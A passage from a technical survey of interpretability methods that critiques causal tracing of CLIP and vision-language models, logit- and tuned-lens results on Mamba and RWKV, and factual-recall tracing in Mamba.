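In the counting model, a map of where counts can be read would mislead about which tokens affect the answer. It would show accurate counts on the object tokens in the last layer, where altering those tokens has no effect, and inaccurate counts in the middle layers, where altering a single object token can change the answer. Huang and Chang trained probes and did not test the logit lens, which would apply the output matrix to the object tokens. But the lens is unlikely to read a count that a trained linear probe can't.

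*The Explainability Illusion* adds evidence from dozens of pretrained models. For each picture, it compares the average lens score for the correct class on the object's tokens with the average on the background tokens. When only the class token feeds the output, it usually takes these scores from the next-to-last layer, where the other tokens can still affect the answer. Object tokens scored higher in 98.4 per cent of pictures for one ViT-B/16 classifier but in only 1.4 per cent for DeiT-S/16, which was also accurate. For CLIP-B/16, using captions instead of class labels, the figure was 2.0 per cent.

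Training may put little constraint on which classes image tokens decode to through the output matrix, as long as attention can extract the right information from them. This explanation is more plausible than DeiT-S/16 recognising nearly everything by its background, which seems unlikely.

### Paired pictures as a corruption

Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject of a sentence with random noise. In the counting model, noise over B would produce a texture that never appeared in fine-tuning, where every cell was either black or empty. The model might count it as one object, several or none. Removing B instead gives another valid picture with a known count.

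The pair also makes the result for object A interpretable. The inputs differ only in B's cells, so a difference between the runs at any other token must have arrived through attention. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes two further advantages of swapping words in a prompt: either prompt can serve as the clean one, and the wrong answer is known in advance, so the logit difference is well defined.

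The choice of corruption can change the result. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, compared noise with pairs of photographs that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy or a goat lying on grass. In BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, noise made only the last MLP layer look important, while the pairs also showed effects in the middle layers. They prefer the pairs because noise creates unnatural images and because the middle layers matter in language models too. The second reason would be circular in a test of whether the GPT findings carry over, since it assumes that they do, but the first would still apply.

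The backgrounds can also vary in Golovanevsky and colleagues' pairs of photographs, although the team got similar results when they used an image generator to change a single property of one photograph. Even with a perfect pair, only the two inputs are natural, because combining A's token from one picture with the rest of the activations from the other puts the model in a state that no picture would produce.

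### How far the counting results generalise

Huang and Chang used one trained model, two black shapes and one task. Their objects line up with the grid and have no informative background, unlike most objects in photographs. The exact layers and the "one more" behaviour could easily be specific to this model.

There is more evidence for the shift from image tokens to the position that produces the answer. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) exchanged activations between 100 pairs of dot pictures in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that accepts images. Exchanging all the image tokens strongly affected the answer before layer 15. From layer 15, this effect dropped sharply, while the effect of exchanging the prompt's last token rose to a peak at layer 23. Because they exchanged all the image tokens together, the experiment doesn't test whether the tokens for a single dot carry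 information about the other dots.

Che and colleagues also warn that probes are unreliable on simple synthetic pictures, where a linear probe can count with over 99 per cent accuracy before the model has processed anything. This objection applies less to Huang and Chang's probes, which read one token at a time and did poorly in the early layers.

The order in which tokens become readable seems to depend on the model. In the counting model, the class token reached 90 per cent before the object tokens did. In CLIP ViT-L/14, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that the class token held less class information than the average ordinary image token in the middle layers and overtook it only near the end. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that probes on individual tokens did very poorly in a classifier with a class token, unlike probes on the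 counting model's object tokens in late layers. Pretrained models differ even on synthetic tasks. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) found that several vision transformers, but not all, use a two-stage process to judge whether two objects are the same.

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) tested interventions on the activations of a ViT-B/16 as it processed photographs. A linear probe predicted how far away each square of an indoor scene was, and removing the single direction the probe used raised its error by 49 to 165 per cent, depending on the layer. This measures the effect on the probe, not on the model's classification, so it can't show that the model uses depth. Sanghavi also exchanged the depth component between 20 pairs of pictures. When the exchange was made in the middle layers, 76 per cent of its effect on the probe remained one layer later. When it was made in early layers,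 less than 5 per cent remained after two layers. Later layers can therefore undo a change to an image token in photographs too, which is a reason to measure an intervention's effect at the model's output.

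## Causal tracing in CLIP's image encoder

In Huang and Chang's pictures, every object fills whole cells of the grid, so it is clear which tokens show it. Objects in photographs don't fit the grid as neatly. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) applied causal tracing to CLIP's image encoder, using pictures in which a box marks the object that a caption describes. They tested whether the tokens with the largest effect on CLIP's output lie inside the box, much as GPT's early site lies on the subject's own tokens. They found almost no relationship between a token's effect and whether it lay inside the box, and suggest that CLIP relies on information spread well beyond the object.

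### Similarity in place of probability

CLIP's image encoder produces a vector, not an answer with a probability. Kumar S and colleagues therefore score each run by the similarity between the picture $I$ and the caption $T$:

$$s(I,T)=\langle f_{\text{img}}(I),\,f_{\text{text}}(T)\rangle$$

The clean, corrupted and restored runs work as they do in GPT, except that the corruption is Gaussian noise added to the picture. The recovery from restoring token $t$ at layer $l$ is

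$$\Gamma_{l,t}=\frac{s_{\text{restored}}-s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

This is the indirect effect, calculated from a similarity score instead of the answer probability used in the GPT version. If the similarity is 0.30 in the clean run, 0.20 with noise and 0.26 after restoring a token, then Γ = (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.6.

Using similarity instead of probability has a drawback, because a picture's similarity to every caption can rise at once, whereas the probability of "Seattle" can rise only if the probability of other words falls. Suppose the figures above are for "the lady with the blue shirt", and that the same picture scores 0.15, 0.05 and 0.11 with "a bowl of soup". Γ is again 0.6. The restored token has helped both captions equally, so what it brought back isn't specific to the lady. It may be just the look of an undamaged photograph. Subtracting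 the similarity to a wrong caption would remove such effects, as the difference between two logits did for the counting model, but Kumar S and colleagues score each picture with only one caption.

Like any indirect effect, Γ becomes erratic when the corruption does little damage, but Kumar S and colleagues don't describe a minimum gap between the clean and corrupted scores. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) used a stricter rule in a related experiment, keeping only the pictures for which a model answered a question correctly before the corruption and wrongly after it.

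### What the damage removes, and where it enters

Meng and colleagues added noise only to the subject of a sentence, so their traces show where GPT handles information about the subject. Kumar S and colleagues corrupt the whole image. Restoring a background token therefore also restores information, which may make the caption more likely. For example, a patch of sea makes "the man on the surfboard" more likely. Vilas and colleagues had found that surroundings carry a good deal of class evidence in image classifiers. A high Γ may therefore be correct for some tokens outside the box. Adding noise only inside the box would be closer to the original method.

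For larger models, Kumar S and colleagues used blur and diffusion noise instead. Diffusion noise is the kind that image generators learn to remove. In its standard form, it fades the picture $x$ as it adds random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

A smaller $\bar\alpha$ leaves less of the picture. Blur removes fine detail but keeps large patches of colour, so a blurred picture may still show that someone is wearing a blue shirt. Because a trace's findings depend on what the damage removed, a trace that used blur would hardly detect the shirt's colour. *V-SEAM* (2025) describes a method for question-answering models that makes the damage more specific. The experimenter edits one attribute, object or relation in the picture and then restores only the tokens that the edit changed.

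Where a model is corrupted also limits what a trace can test. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, built an earlier tracing tool for the question-answering model BLIP. They used the same ratio Γ, with the probability of the correct answer as the score. But they corrupted the image encoder's 577 output vectors, multiplying them by random noise, and restored states only in the parts of BLIP that read the question and write the answer. Their experiment therefore couldn't test the image encoder. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also adds noise to the image tokens instead of the pixels. It does so at the first layer, with enough noise to reduce accuracy to chance.

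Across 200 questions about colour, Palit and colleagues found noticeable effects only in the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the answer decoder. They suggest that BLIP may not use the picture until those layers, or that its final layers override the earlier ones. BLIP's design could also explain the result, because the question encoder receives the image vectors repeatedly as it runs, so a state restored in an early layer takes in corrupted image information again in later ones. In Kumar S and colleagues' experiment, the noise enters only at the pixels, though noisy neighbouring tokens can still corrupt a restored token.

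### The correlation with the target object

Kumar S and colleagues compare each image token's square $P_t$ with the box $B$ around the target object by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(P_t,B)=\frac{|P_t\cap B|}{|P_t\cup B|}$$

Over 100 samples, the correlation between Γ and this overlap was 0.062, so overlap accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation in Γ. The correlation was also weak within each layer, though it rose slightly in the later layers. Kumar S and colleagues single out an example in which a token with Γ = 0.718 has an overlap of only 0.049 with the box, and several other tokens with high Γ have no overlap. They don't name the version of CLIP or the dataset.

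In causal tracing of six larger vision-language models, including LLaVA and Qwen-2.5, the correlations ranged from 0.001 to 0.091 under diffusion noise and from −0.022 to 0.052 under blur.

### Why a token on the target can score 0.05

Intersection over union is a standard way to compare two boxes of similar size. It works badly for a small square and a large box, because the union is always at least as big as the box. Take one token as the unit of area, let $n$ be the area of the box, and let $f$ be the fraction of the token that lies inside it. Then

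$$\text{IoU}=\frac{f}{1+n-f}$$

A token that lies wholly inside a box of 20 tokens has $f=1$ and scores 1/20, or 0.05, the highest possible score for that box.

The token with an overlap of 0.049 may therefore be on the target. The token is entirely inside the box if the box has an area of 20.4 tokens, about half inside if the area is 10 tokens, and about a seventh inside if it is 2 tokens. In a CLIP model with 196 image tokens, a box of 20.4 tokens covers about a tenth of the picture, a plausible size for a person in a photograph. Kumar S and colleagues don't report the size of the box, so we can't conclude from their example that an influential token was off the target.

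Low overlap values alone don't produce a low correlation, because correlation ignores scale. Within one picture, it hardly matters whether a token inside the box counts as 0.05 or as 1. But combining pictures with boxes of different sizes in one calculation can lower the correlation. Suppose two pictures have 196 tokens each, one with a box of 4 tokens and the other with a box of 100, and Γ is 0.1 for every token inside a box and 0 elsewhere. Influence and location then match perfectly, but the overlap is 0.25 for tokens in the small box and 0.01 for tokens in the large one, so the correlation across both pictures is only 0.34. Replacing IoU with the fraction of each token inside the box would raise it to 1.

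How much pooling distorts the real result depends on the data. If Γ shrank in proportion to the size of the box, the pooled correlation in this example would be perfect. Kumar S and colleagues don't say whether 0.062 comes from pooling all tokens or from averaging separate correlations.

A correlation over all tokens is also higher when every token on the object matters about equally. Several tokens on a blue shirt probably carry much the same information, and restoring one while the rest stay noisy may have little effect. If one token in a box of 20 has Γ = 0.7 and the other 195 tokens in the picture have Γ = 0, the correlation is just 0.21, even though the only influential token is on the object.

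Results from Bhutani and colleagues suggest that the effect really is this uneven. They damaged pictures with blur, noise or other changes, then restored groups of image tokens inside the image encoders of four vision-language models, one of which uses CLIP's encoder. They ranked the tokens by how much restoring each one was likely to move the model back towards its original answer. Restoring the top 12 to 23 tokens repaired half as many answers as restoring all of them, and matching that with randomly chosen tokens took four to fifteen times as many. A few tokens therefore account for much of the effect, but restoring just one is usually not enough. A more informative test would restore all the tokens inside the box together and compare the result with restoring an equal number outside it.

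The two invented examples still give correlations well above 0.062, so these objections weaken the result but don't fully explain it. The influential tokens with no overlap are better evidence, because their overlap is zero on any measure. But a box that covers a tenth of the picture leaves about nine-tenths of the tokens outside, so some of those should have high values anyway. The relevant test is whether the top tokens fall inside the box more often than random tokens would.

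One of Kumar S and colleagues' results for the larger models suggests that influential tokens might tend to lie on the target. For LLaVA-1.5 under diffusion noise, they report that two top-$k$ lists of tokens share 2.0 tokens on average. They don't define the lists, but the reported ratio of intersection to union, 0.124, implies about ten tokens in each. Two random lists of that length, drawn from LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, would share only 10 × 10 / 576 = 0.17 tokens on average. If one list ranks tokens by Γ and the other by overlap with the box, the result would show a clear tendency for influential tokens to lie on the target, even though the model's overall correlation was 0.051. The table should be read with some caution, since it also gives a negative ratio for SmolVLM, which is impossible.

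### Tokens that cannot matter and vectors that must

The original CLIP vision transformers compute their output from only the class token after the last block, so restoring an image token there always gives a Γ of zero. Because Γ doesn't vary, that layer has no defined correlation. Including its tokens in a pooled calculation adds many zeros inside the box that give no information about the model. Kumar S and colleagues don't specify whether they restored activations before or after each block, or how they treated the class token, which covers no part of the picture.

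At the output, by contrast, restoring the vector that CLIP compares with a caption must restore the whole score. In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) restored activations near this point in CLIP ViT-B/32. Restoring pooled activations or their projection into the shared space raised the cosine with the correct caption by about 0.05 to 0.07 on average, while restoring single attention heads did little. Activations from randomly chosen donors had a smaller effect, so the rise wasn't due to just any disturbance. However, the architecture largely guarantees that the effect is strongest near the output.

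It is also unclear what Thube restored. According to the general description of the trials, the two runs use the same image with different statements. CLIP encodes images and text separately, so the image encoder's activations would be identical in both runs, and restoring one would change nothing. The shifts must come from the text encoder or from runs that used different images, so they are weak evidence about where the image encoder stores anything.

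### Information that moves between squares

Even with a perfect measure of overlap, influential tokens could fall outside the box because attention mixes information between tokens. By the middle of the network, a token over the floor may hold information about the lady. CLIP would then be relying on the right object, and only the token's position would be misleading. The same thing happened in the counting model when the token for an unchanged object held information about a missing one.

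Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found direct evidence of such movement in CLIP ViT-L/14. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and found where each feature was most active. Then they traced the activation back through the network to find the input patches that caused it. They call this procedure Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). One feature, which they label "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but its cause was spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature needed both the pills and a frowning face.

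One test of CaFE started from a blank image and added squares of the original image, one at a time. Squares chosen by CaFE restored a feature's activation much more effectively than squares where the feature was most active. This held across layers, and CaFE helped a little even with features whose activation stayed close to its causes.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features that were active in a different location from their cause were rare before layer 9, and the few they found there were active only on the class token. The share of these features peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22 of 24. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. The share also gives every feature equal weight, whatever its effect on the output, so a few of these features could matter more than 14 per cent suggests.

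These results make it plausible that movement lowers the correlation in CLIP's later layers, but they don't explain the weak correlation in the early layers, where tokens still depend mostly on their own squares. If movement were the main cause, the correlation should start high and fall with depth, but Kumar S and colleagues found it weak from the start and slightly higher near the end. For the early layers, more likely explanations are evidence in the surroundings, shared information among tokens and the problems with the measurement.

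### High-norm background tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small share of image tokens, about 2 per cent in a large DINOv2 model, end up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These high-norm tokens tend to appear in uniform background areas, where a square looks much like its neighbours. Linear probes recovered the square's position and pixels less well from them than from ordinary tokens, but identified the class of the picture better. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses the tokens of uninformative squares as scratch space for information about the whole picture. Adding a few blank tokens, called registers, during training removed the effect. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, also has high-norm tokens.

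Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the tests on more models. They trained classifiers on single tokens from OpenCLIP-B:

| Token | Classification accuracy | Error in reconstructing its own square |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 75.77% | not tested |
| High-norm token | 69.48% | 983.69 |
| Ordinary image token | 59.22% | 572.54 |

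Baxevanakis and colleagues reported results that conflicted with parts of the original account. They found high-norm tokens in small models as well as large ones, and tokens in DINOv2-L that attracted a lot of attention without having a high norm. In OpenCLIP-B, a token's exact position could be predicted slightly more often from high-norm tokens than from ordinary ones (8.19 against 6.76 per cent of the time), though the average error was larger for high-norm tokens.

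A high-norm token could easily be both influential and far from the object. That would fit the idea of movement if CLIP used the token to store facts about the object, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that it does. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, high-norm tokens appear after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons seem to drive them. Jiang and colleagues could move the high norms to any square, or to an extra blank token outside the picture, by editing the activations of ten such neurons from the early layers.

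They then set those neurons to zero, which removed the high-norm tokens and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent. Next, they gave each attention head a constant key and value to attend to, averaged over 1,000 pictures. Accuracy returned to 71.3 per cent, although the constant contained nothing specific to the picture being classified. For this task, the model needs something to attend to, but doesn't seem to need the picture-specific content of the high-norm tokens. A probe can still read the class from those tokens, so this is another case of readable information that the model can do without.

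This suggests a less interesting reason for a high Γ. High-norm tokens form mainly in uniform areas, and noise leaves few such areas. If the noise stops such a token from forming, or makes it form elsewhere, then restoring the clean token brings back something CLIP needs for every picture. Γ would then be high even if the token contained no information about the lady in the blue shirt. Nobody has tested this, and Kumar S and colleagues don't report the norms of their influential tokens. Bhutani and colleagues also mention high-norm tokens as a possible reason why so few tokens carry so much of the effect in their experiments.

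A trace that adds noise only to the pixels inside the box could separate these explanations. Any effect from restoring a token outside the box would then have to come from a change that attention had carried there, as in the counting experiments. Scoring the difference between the right caption and a wrong one would also filter out high-norm tokens that serve only as attention sinks. If background tokens still had an effect, CaFE could trace them back to the pixels and show whether their content came from the object.

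## The logit lens and tuned lens on Mamba and RWKV

Mamba and RWKV predict the next token at every position, as GPT does, so they avoid the main problems that images cause for the logit lens. But they have no attention. Paulo and colleagues tested whether the logit lens and the tuned lens work without it, using Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter version of RWKV-v4.

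RWKV (Receptance-Weighted Key Value) is a recurrent network that keeps more of a transformer's layout than Mamba does. Each layer has a time-mixing module, which carries information from token to token, and a channel-mixing module, which has a role similar to an MLP's. Both modules read a normalised copy of the residual stream and add their output to the stream.

### Why the position of the normalisation matters

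The lenses need a running sum, not attention, and pre-norm models keep one. Post-norm models normalise the sum itself after each addition:

$$\text{pre-norm: } h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell(\text{Norm}[h_\ell]) \qquad \text{post-norm: } h_{\ell+1}=\text{Norm}[h_\ell+F_\ell(h_\ell)]$$

If the later updates are set to zero, $h_\ell$ reaches the final normalisation unchanged in a pre-norm model. In a post-norm model, it still passes through every later layer's normalisation, each of which scales some coordinates more than others. The lens formula omits these normalisations.

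Post-norm also shrinks early contributions, so an early state is a much smaller part of what the output matrix receives than in a pre-norm model. Suppose the stream starts with length 1, and ten layers each add an update of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. In a pre-norm model, the final length is √11, or about 3.3, so the starting vector is still 0.30 times as long as the final one. A post-norm model resets the length to 1 after each addition, which divides the starting vector by √2 at every layer and leaves only 1/32 of it, or about 0.03, after ten layers.

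This fits Paulo and colleagues' doubt about post-norm models but doesn't prove that the lens fails on them. Belrose and colleagues left one post-norm model, OPT 350M, out of their results. Mamba and RWKV are both pre-norm, so the doubt doesn't apply to them.

A running sum makes the formula valid, but the middle layers could still hold nothing that resembles a prediction. Belrose and colleagues give a reason to expect that they do, which they take from earlier work on image classifiers. If the updates are small, the loss at the last layer is roughly the loss from decoding layer $\ell$ directly, plus one term for each later update:

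$$\text{loss}(h_L)\approx\text{loss}(h_\ell)+\sum_{j\ge\ell}\Big\langle F_j(h_j),\,\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}\Big\rangle$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours updates that point against the gradient, each of which improves the prediction a little. In Pythia 6.9B, a transformer, the updates at every layer pointed against the gradient at least 95 per cent of the time, though the cosine between an update and the gradient never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value.

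The argument applies to any network with residual connections, so it should cover Mamba and RWKV, but Paulo and colleagues didn't repeat the measurement on them. The argument is also weakest where updates are large. When Belrose and colleagues deleted the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, only deleting the first layer did serious damage, which suggests that this layer does something other than make a small refinement.

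### Training the lenses on the Pile

Paulo and colleagues followed Belrose and colleagues' procedure as closely as they could, using a lightly modified copy of the original code. The procedure uses KL divergence to measure how far a lens's predicted probability distribution is from the model's final one. In the original version, every map starts as the identity, so each tuned lens begins as a logit lens. Training then runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 65.5 million tokens in total.

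The text came from the validation set of the Pile, a large public collection of documents. Mamba, RWKV-v4 and the Pythia transformers used for comparison were all trained on the Pile's training set. A lens can score badly because the layer is hard to decode or because the text is unlike the model's training data. If Mamba had been trained on other documents, that mismatch might have raised its whole curve, making it impossible to tell how much of the gap came from the architecture. Shared training data largely removes this problem, but the models still differed in other ways, one of which turned out to matter.

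### Perplexity at each depth

Paulo and colleagues measured each lens by its perplexity, which is lower when the lens gives the actual next token a higher probability. They report the results as curves, with no table of values:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Tuned lens against logit lens | Tuned lens clearly lower at every layer |
| Tuned lens from early to late layers | Falls steadily with depth |
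| Logit lens, Mamba against RWKV-v4, early layers | Mamba much higher |
| Logit lens, Mamba against RWKV-v4, late layers | About equal |
| Tuned lens, Mamba against RWKV-v4 and Pythia | Mamba higher at the same fraction of depth, for all sizes |

The first result is limited evidence that the method transfers, because the logit lens is the tuned lens with the identity as its map, so a trained map should rarely do worse. The steady fall with depth is better evidence, because the tuned lens's design doesn't force each layer to be easier to decode than the one before, and the same pattern appears in transformers.

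*Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), a later version of the same paper, plots the curves for Pythia 1.4B, Mamba 1.4B and RWKV 1.5B. The RWKV model in the plot is half the size of the one named in the text, and closer in size to the other two.

The plot's vertical axis runs from 0 to 35 bits per byte. A lens that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would need 15.6 bits per token, or about 4 bits per byte if the average token has four bytes. The axis range therefore suggests that some readings are far worse than a uniform guess, which can only happen if the lens assigns high probability to the wrong token.

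### Tied embeddings

Paulo and colleagues attribute Mamba's poor early readings to its tied embeddings. The Mamba models use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to produce the output, while the RWKV and Pythia models use separate matrices.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Take a vocabulary of two words, with "Space" at (1, 0) and "Needle" at (0, 1), and leave out normalisation. The model reads "Space" and should predict "Needle". With tied embeddings, the score for a word is the inner product of the stream with that word's own input vector:

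| Point in the network | Stream | Score for "Space" | Score for "Needle" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | Space |
| After the first layer | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.3 | Space |
| After the last layer | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 | Needle |

With a shared embedding matrix, the lens returns the current word until the layers have removed it from the stream and written the next one. With separate matrices, the output vector for "Needle" could be (1, 0). The input for "Space" would then decode to "Needle" before any layer had run, because the model would have learned in its embeddings which word usually follows "Space".

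The example also shows how a reading can be worse than a guess. If the first row's scores were 10 and 0, "Needle" would get a probability of about 0.00005. That gives a loss of 14.4 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even guess between the two words. Text seldom has the same token twice in a row, so a lens that assigns high probability to the current token is nearly always wrong in this way.

Tying is a less convincing explanation for the higher perplexity of Mamba's tuned lens, because a trained map can undo the effect. In the example, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), which decodes to "Needle". Paulo and colleagues offer tying as an explanation there only as a hypothesis. Yet when they ran a tuned lens on Mamba-130m with a phrase that repeated "like this" and "like that", the early layers still returned the input tokens.

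One possible reason is that training stopped too soon. The map starts as the identity, so it must change more when the untrained lens assigns high probability to wrong tokens, and 250 steps may be enough for Pythia but not for Mamba. Longer training would test this. If the gap remained, the more likely cause would be that Mamba forms its prediction in later layers.

### GPT-2 ties its embeddings too

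Using a single matrix for input and output does not seem to be enough to make early layers decode to the input token. GPT-2 also ties its matrices this way, but in the original logit lens experiments in 2020, its early layers almost never decoded to the input token. They decoded to nonsense or to simple guesses at the next word, often of the right grammatical type. By KL divergence, the decoded distribution after the first layer was already closer to the final output than to the input.

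GPT-2 doesn't discard the input completely. A later addition to the same work tracked the input token's rank and found that it often stayed in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000, which is still far from the top. The early layers preserved the rare word "plasma" especially well.

Weight tying therefore explains why the residual stream decodes to the input token before the first layer, but not how many layers this lasts. That depends on how quickly the layers move the stream away from the input embedding. In GPT-2, the first layer makes most of this change. Mamba's early blocks apparently change the stream more slowly, perhaps because they have no separate MLP, though Paulo and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

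The comparison with RWKV is inconclusive because RWKV differs from Mamba in its layers as well as its matrices. The logit lens also often returned the input token on the transformers BLOOM and OPT 125M, so the problem isn't specific to recurrent models.

The cleanest test would be to train two copies of the same Mamba model, one with tied input and output embeddings and one with untied embeddings. A test on the existing models would take far less compute. It could remove the current token from the lens's predictions at each layer, rescale the other probabilities and recalculate the perplexity, leaving out the few positions where the next token repeats the current one. If Mamba's perplexity in the early layers fell to RWKV's level, the lens's tendency to return the input token would explain the difference. If it stayed high, something else would also be making the early layers hard to decode.

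### Mamba-2 and other recent models

Few published studies seem to have used either lens on newer recurrent language models, and results for models that mix Mamba with attention are even harder to find. Paulo and colleagues left out StripedHyena 7B, a mixed model, because its attention layers put it outside their definition of a recurrent network.

In *Density Field State Space Models*, Shinde (2026) studied a compressed version of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters and 48 layers. This model also ties its embeddings, but its early layers decoded to unrelated tokens instead of the input, and the readings became meaningful only around layers 27 to 33. So tying didn't have the effect in this model that Paulo and colleagues describe in the original Mamba.

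Shinde concludes that the early layers work in a space unconnected to the vocabulary, and that this differs from the coordinate drift that the tuned lens corrects. The logit lens can't distinguish between these explanations, because either would produce unrelated words. If a tuned lens could recover sensible predictions from the same layers, drift would be the better explanation.

The early layers held information regardless of what the lens returned. Shinde compared hidden states for 445 factual prompts in 19 categories. By layer 2, prompts within a category that used fixed wording, such as currencies or continents, had hidden states much more similar to each other than to those from other categories. Categories with varied wording, such as physics and medicine, showed little or no such grouping. The early layers therefore represented the form of the sentence, which the lens has no obvious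 way to show because it outputs a list of next words.

An intervention gives some support to the middle readings. Shinde swapped the last token's hidden state between prompts about two countries' capitals, and in all 45 pairs the swap reversed which capital was more probable somewhere between layers 32 and 36. That is close to the depth at which the lens's output becomes readable. But the capitals' probabilities were only 0.001 to 0.01, so the model barely predicted either answer. The compression had also reduced most of the weights to one bit and raised the model's perplexity from 14.3 to 49.2. It is hard to know which features of the early layers come from the architecture rather than the compression until someone runs the lens on the uncompressed Mamba-2.

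*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applies the logit lens to Huginn, a transformer that is recurrent in the sense that it passes its vectors through the same layers several times. Huginn still uses attention between tokens, so this doesn't test the lens on state-space layers. The paper also introduces the "coda lens", which might be useful for Mamba. It sends an intermediate vector through the model's own last two blocks before the output matrix, which allows a more complex conversion than an affine map and needs no training. An earlier version of the logit lens that similarly kept GPT-Neo's last layer helped only in part.

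### What the lenses leave out

Neither lens decodes the memories that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each Mamba block has two of these memories, one for its short convolution and one for its state-space layer. RWKV stores its memory as vectors in version 4 and as matrices in version 5.

One passage in the original GPT-2 experiments begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and ends "Other times, when people say", so the next word should be "plasma". GPT-2 ranked the word first only in its last layers. If Mamba gave the same readings, the lens would show when a block wrote "plasma" into the last token's stream, but not whether the memory had held the word all along. Decoding the stream at the first "plasma" would show only what the model had available to store there, not what remained in memory after the words in between.

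GPT-2 has no equivalent gap. Its attention layers use vectors computed from the residual stream at earlier tokens, and those vectors stay fixed as the text continues, whereas Mamba's memory changes with every token.

The output matrix can't decode this memory directly, because the memory has a different shape and different coordinates from the residual stream. What a block reads from the memory also depends on the current token, so the same memory could yield "plasma" after "when people say" and something else after another phrase. A lens for the memory would therefore need a token as well, and its output would describe the memory and token together.

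The memory affects the output, since Paulo and colleagues could steer both Mamba and RWKV-v5 by adding vectors to it. They suggest that future work try to extract predictions directly from the memory.

Even for the residual stream, Paulo and colleagues report no test of whether the later layers of Mamba or RWKV use the same features as the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues ran such a test on a transformer, Pythia 410M. They searched for the directions in its residual stream that most affected the tuned lens, then removed each one from the running model. At layer 18, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the lens mostly relied on features that the model also used. Without such a test, the curves from Paulo and colleagues show only that a trained map can predict the output of Mamba and RWKV from their middle layers.

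## Causal tracing of factual recall in Mamba

The lens experiments on Mamba did not show which activations the model depends on for its answers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau tested this by restoring activations in Mamba-2.8b as it completed facts, such as which sport Michael Jordan played. For comparison, they ran the same experiments on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They found both the early and late sites known from GPT in Mamba's residual stream, but no single component that does what the MLPs do at GPT's early site.

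### The three states of a Mamba block

In place of attention and MLP outputs, each Mamba block computes three states that an experimenter can overwrite. Write $h_i^{\ell-1}$ for the stream at token $i$ as it enters block $\ell$. Leaving out normalisation, the block computes

$$s_i=\text{SSM}\big(\text{SiLU}(\text{Conv}(W_a h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,W_a h_i^{\ell-1}))\big),\qquad g_i=\text{SiLU}(W_g h_i^{\ell-1}),\qquad o_i=W_o\,(s_i\otimes g_i)$$

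and adds $o_i$ to the stream. SSM is the state-space layer, SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, and $\otimes$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

The state-space output $s$ brings in information from earlier tokens, as attention does in GPT. The gate $g$ depends only on the current token's vector, as an MLP's output does. If $s$ and $g$ played the same roles in factual recall as attention and MLPs do in GPT, restoring $g$ should have its main effect at the early site, and restoring $s$ at the late site.

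### A swapped subject in place of noise

Sharma and colleagues used 400 facts from six relations, including the capitals of countries and the headquarters of companies. For each fact, they picked a second subject from the same relation with a different answer. The clean prompt might be "Michael Jordan professionally played", and the corrupted prompt would be the same sentence about Pelé. The indirect effect is the share of the lost probability of "basketball" that returns when an activation from the clean run is restored.

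They preferred the swap to noise because it keeps both prompts natural. Noise may be a bigger problem in Mamba than in GPT because the current token controls what the recurrent memory keeps, so adding noise to a name could also disturb the information stored about the other words.

Swapping the subject's name removes less information than adding noise. Jordan and Pelé are both athletes, so the corrupted run still contains the information that the subject is an athlete. The trace therefore finds where Mamba processes the differences between the two men. The results are only loosely comparable with the noise-based results for GPT-2 XL, but the comparison with Pythia is closer because it uses the same 400 facts.

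They restored residual vectors one at a time and the other states in windows of ten layers. A window covers 16 per cent of Mamba-2.8b's 64 blocks and 31 per cent of Pythia-2.8b's 32 layers. Each Mamba block is also smaller, with about $6d^2$ weights in its three large matrices, compared with about $12d^2$ in a standard transformer layer, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. Wider windows tend to give larger effects, so the locations of the peaks are more comparable between the models than their heights.

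### Two sites in the residual stream

Restoring the residual stream had strong effects in the early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token and in the late layers at the prompt's last token. The paper shows these effects in a heatmap without printed values.

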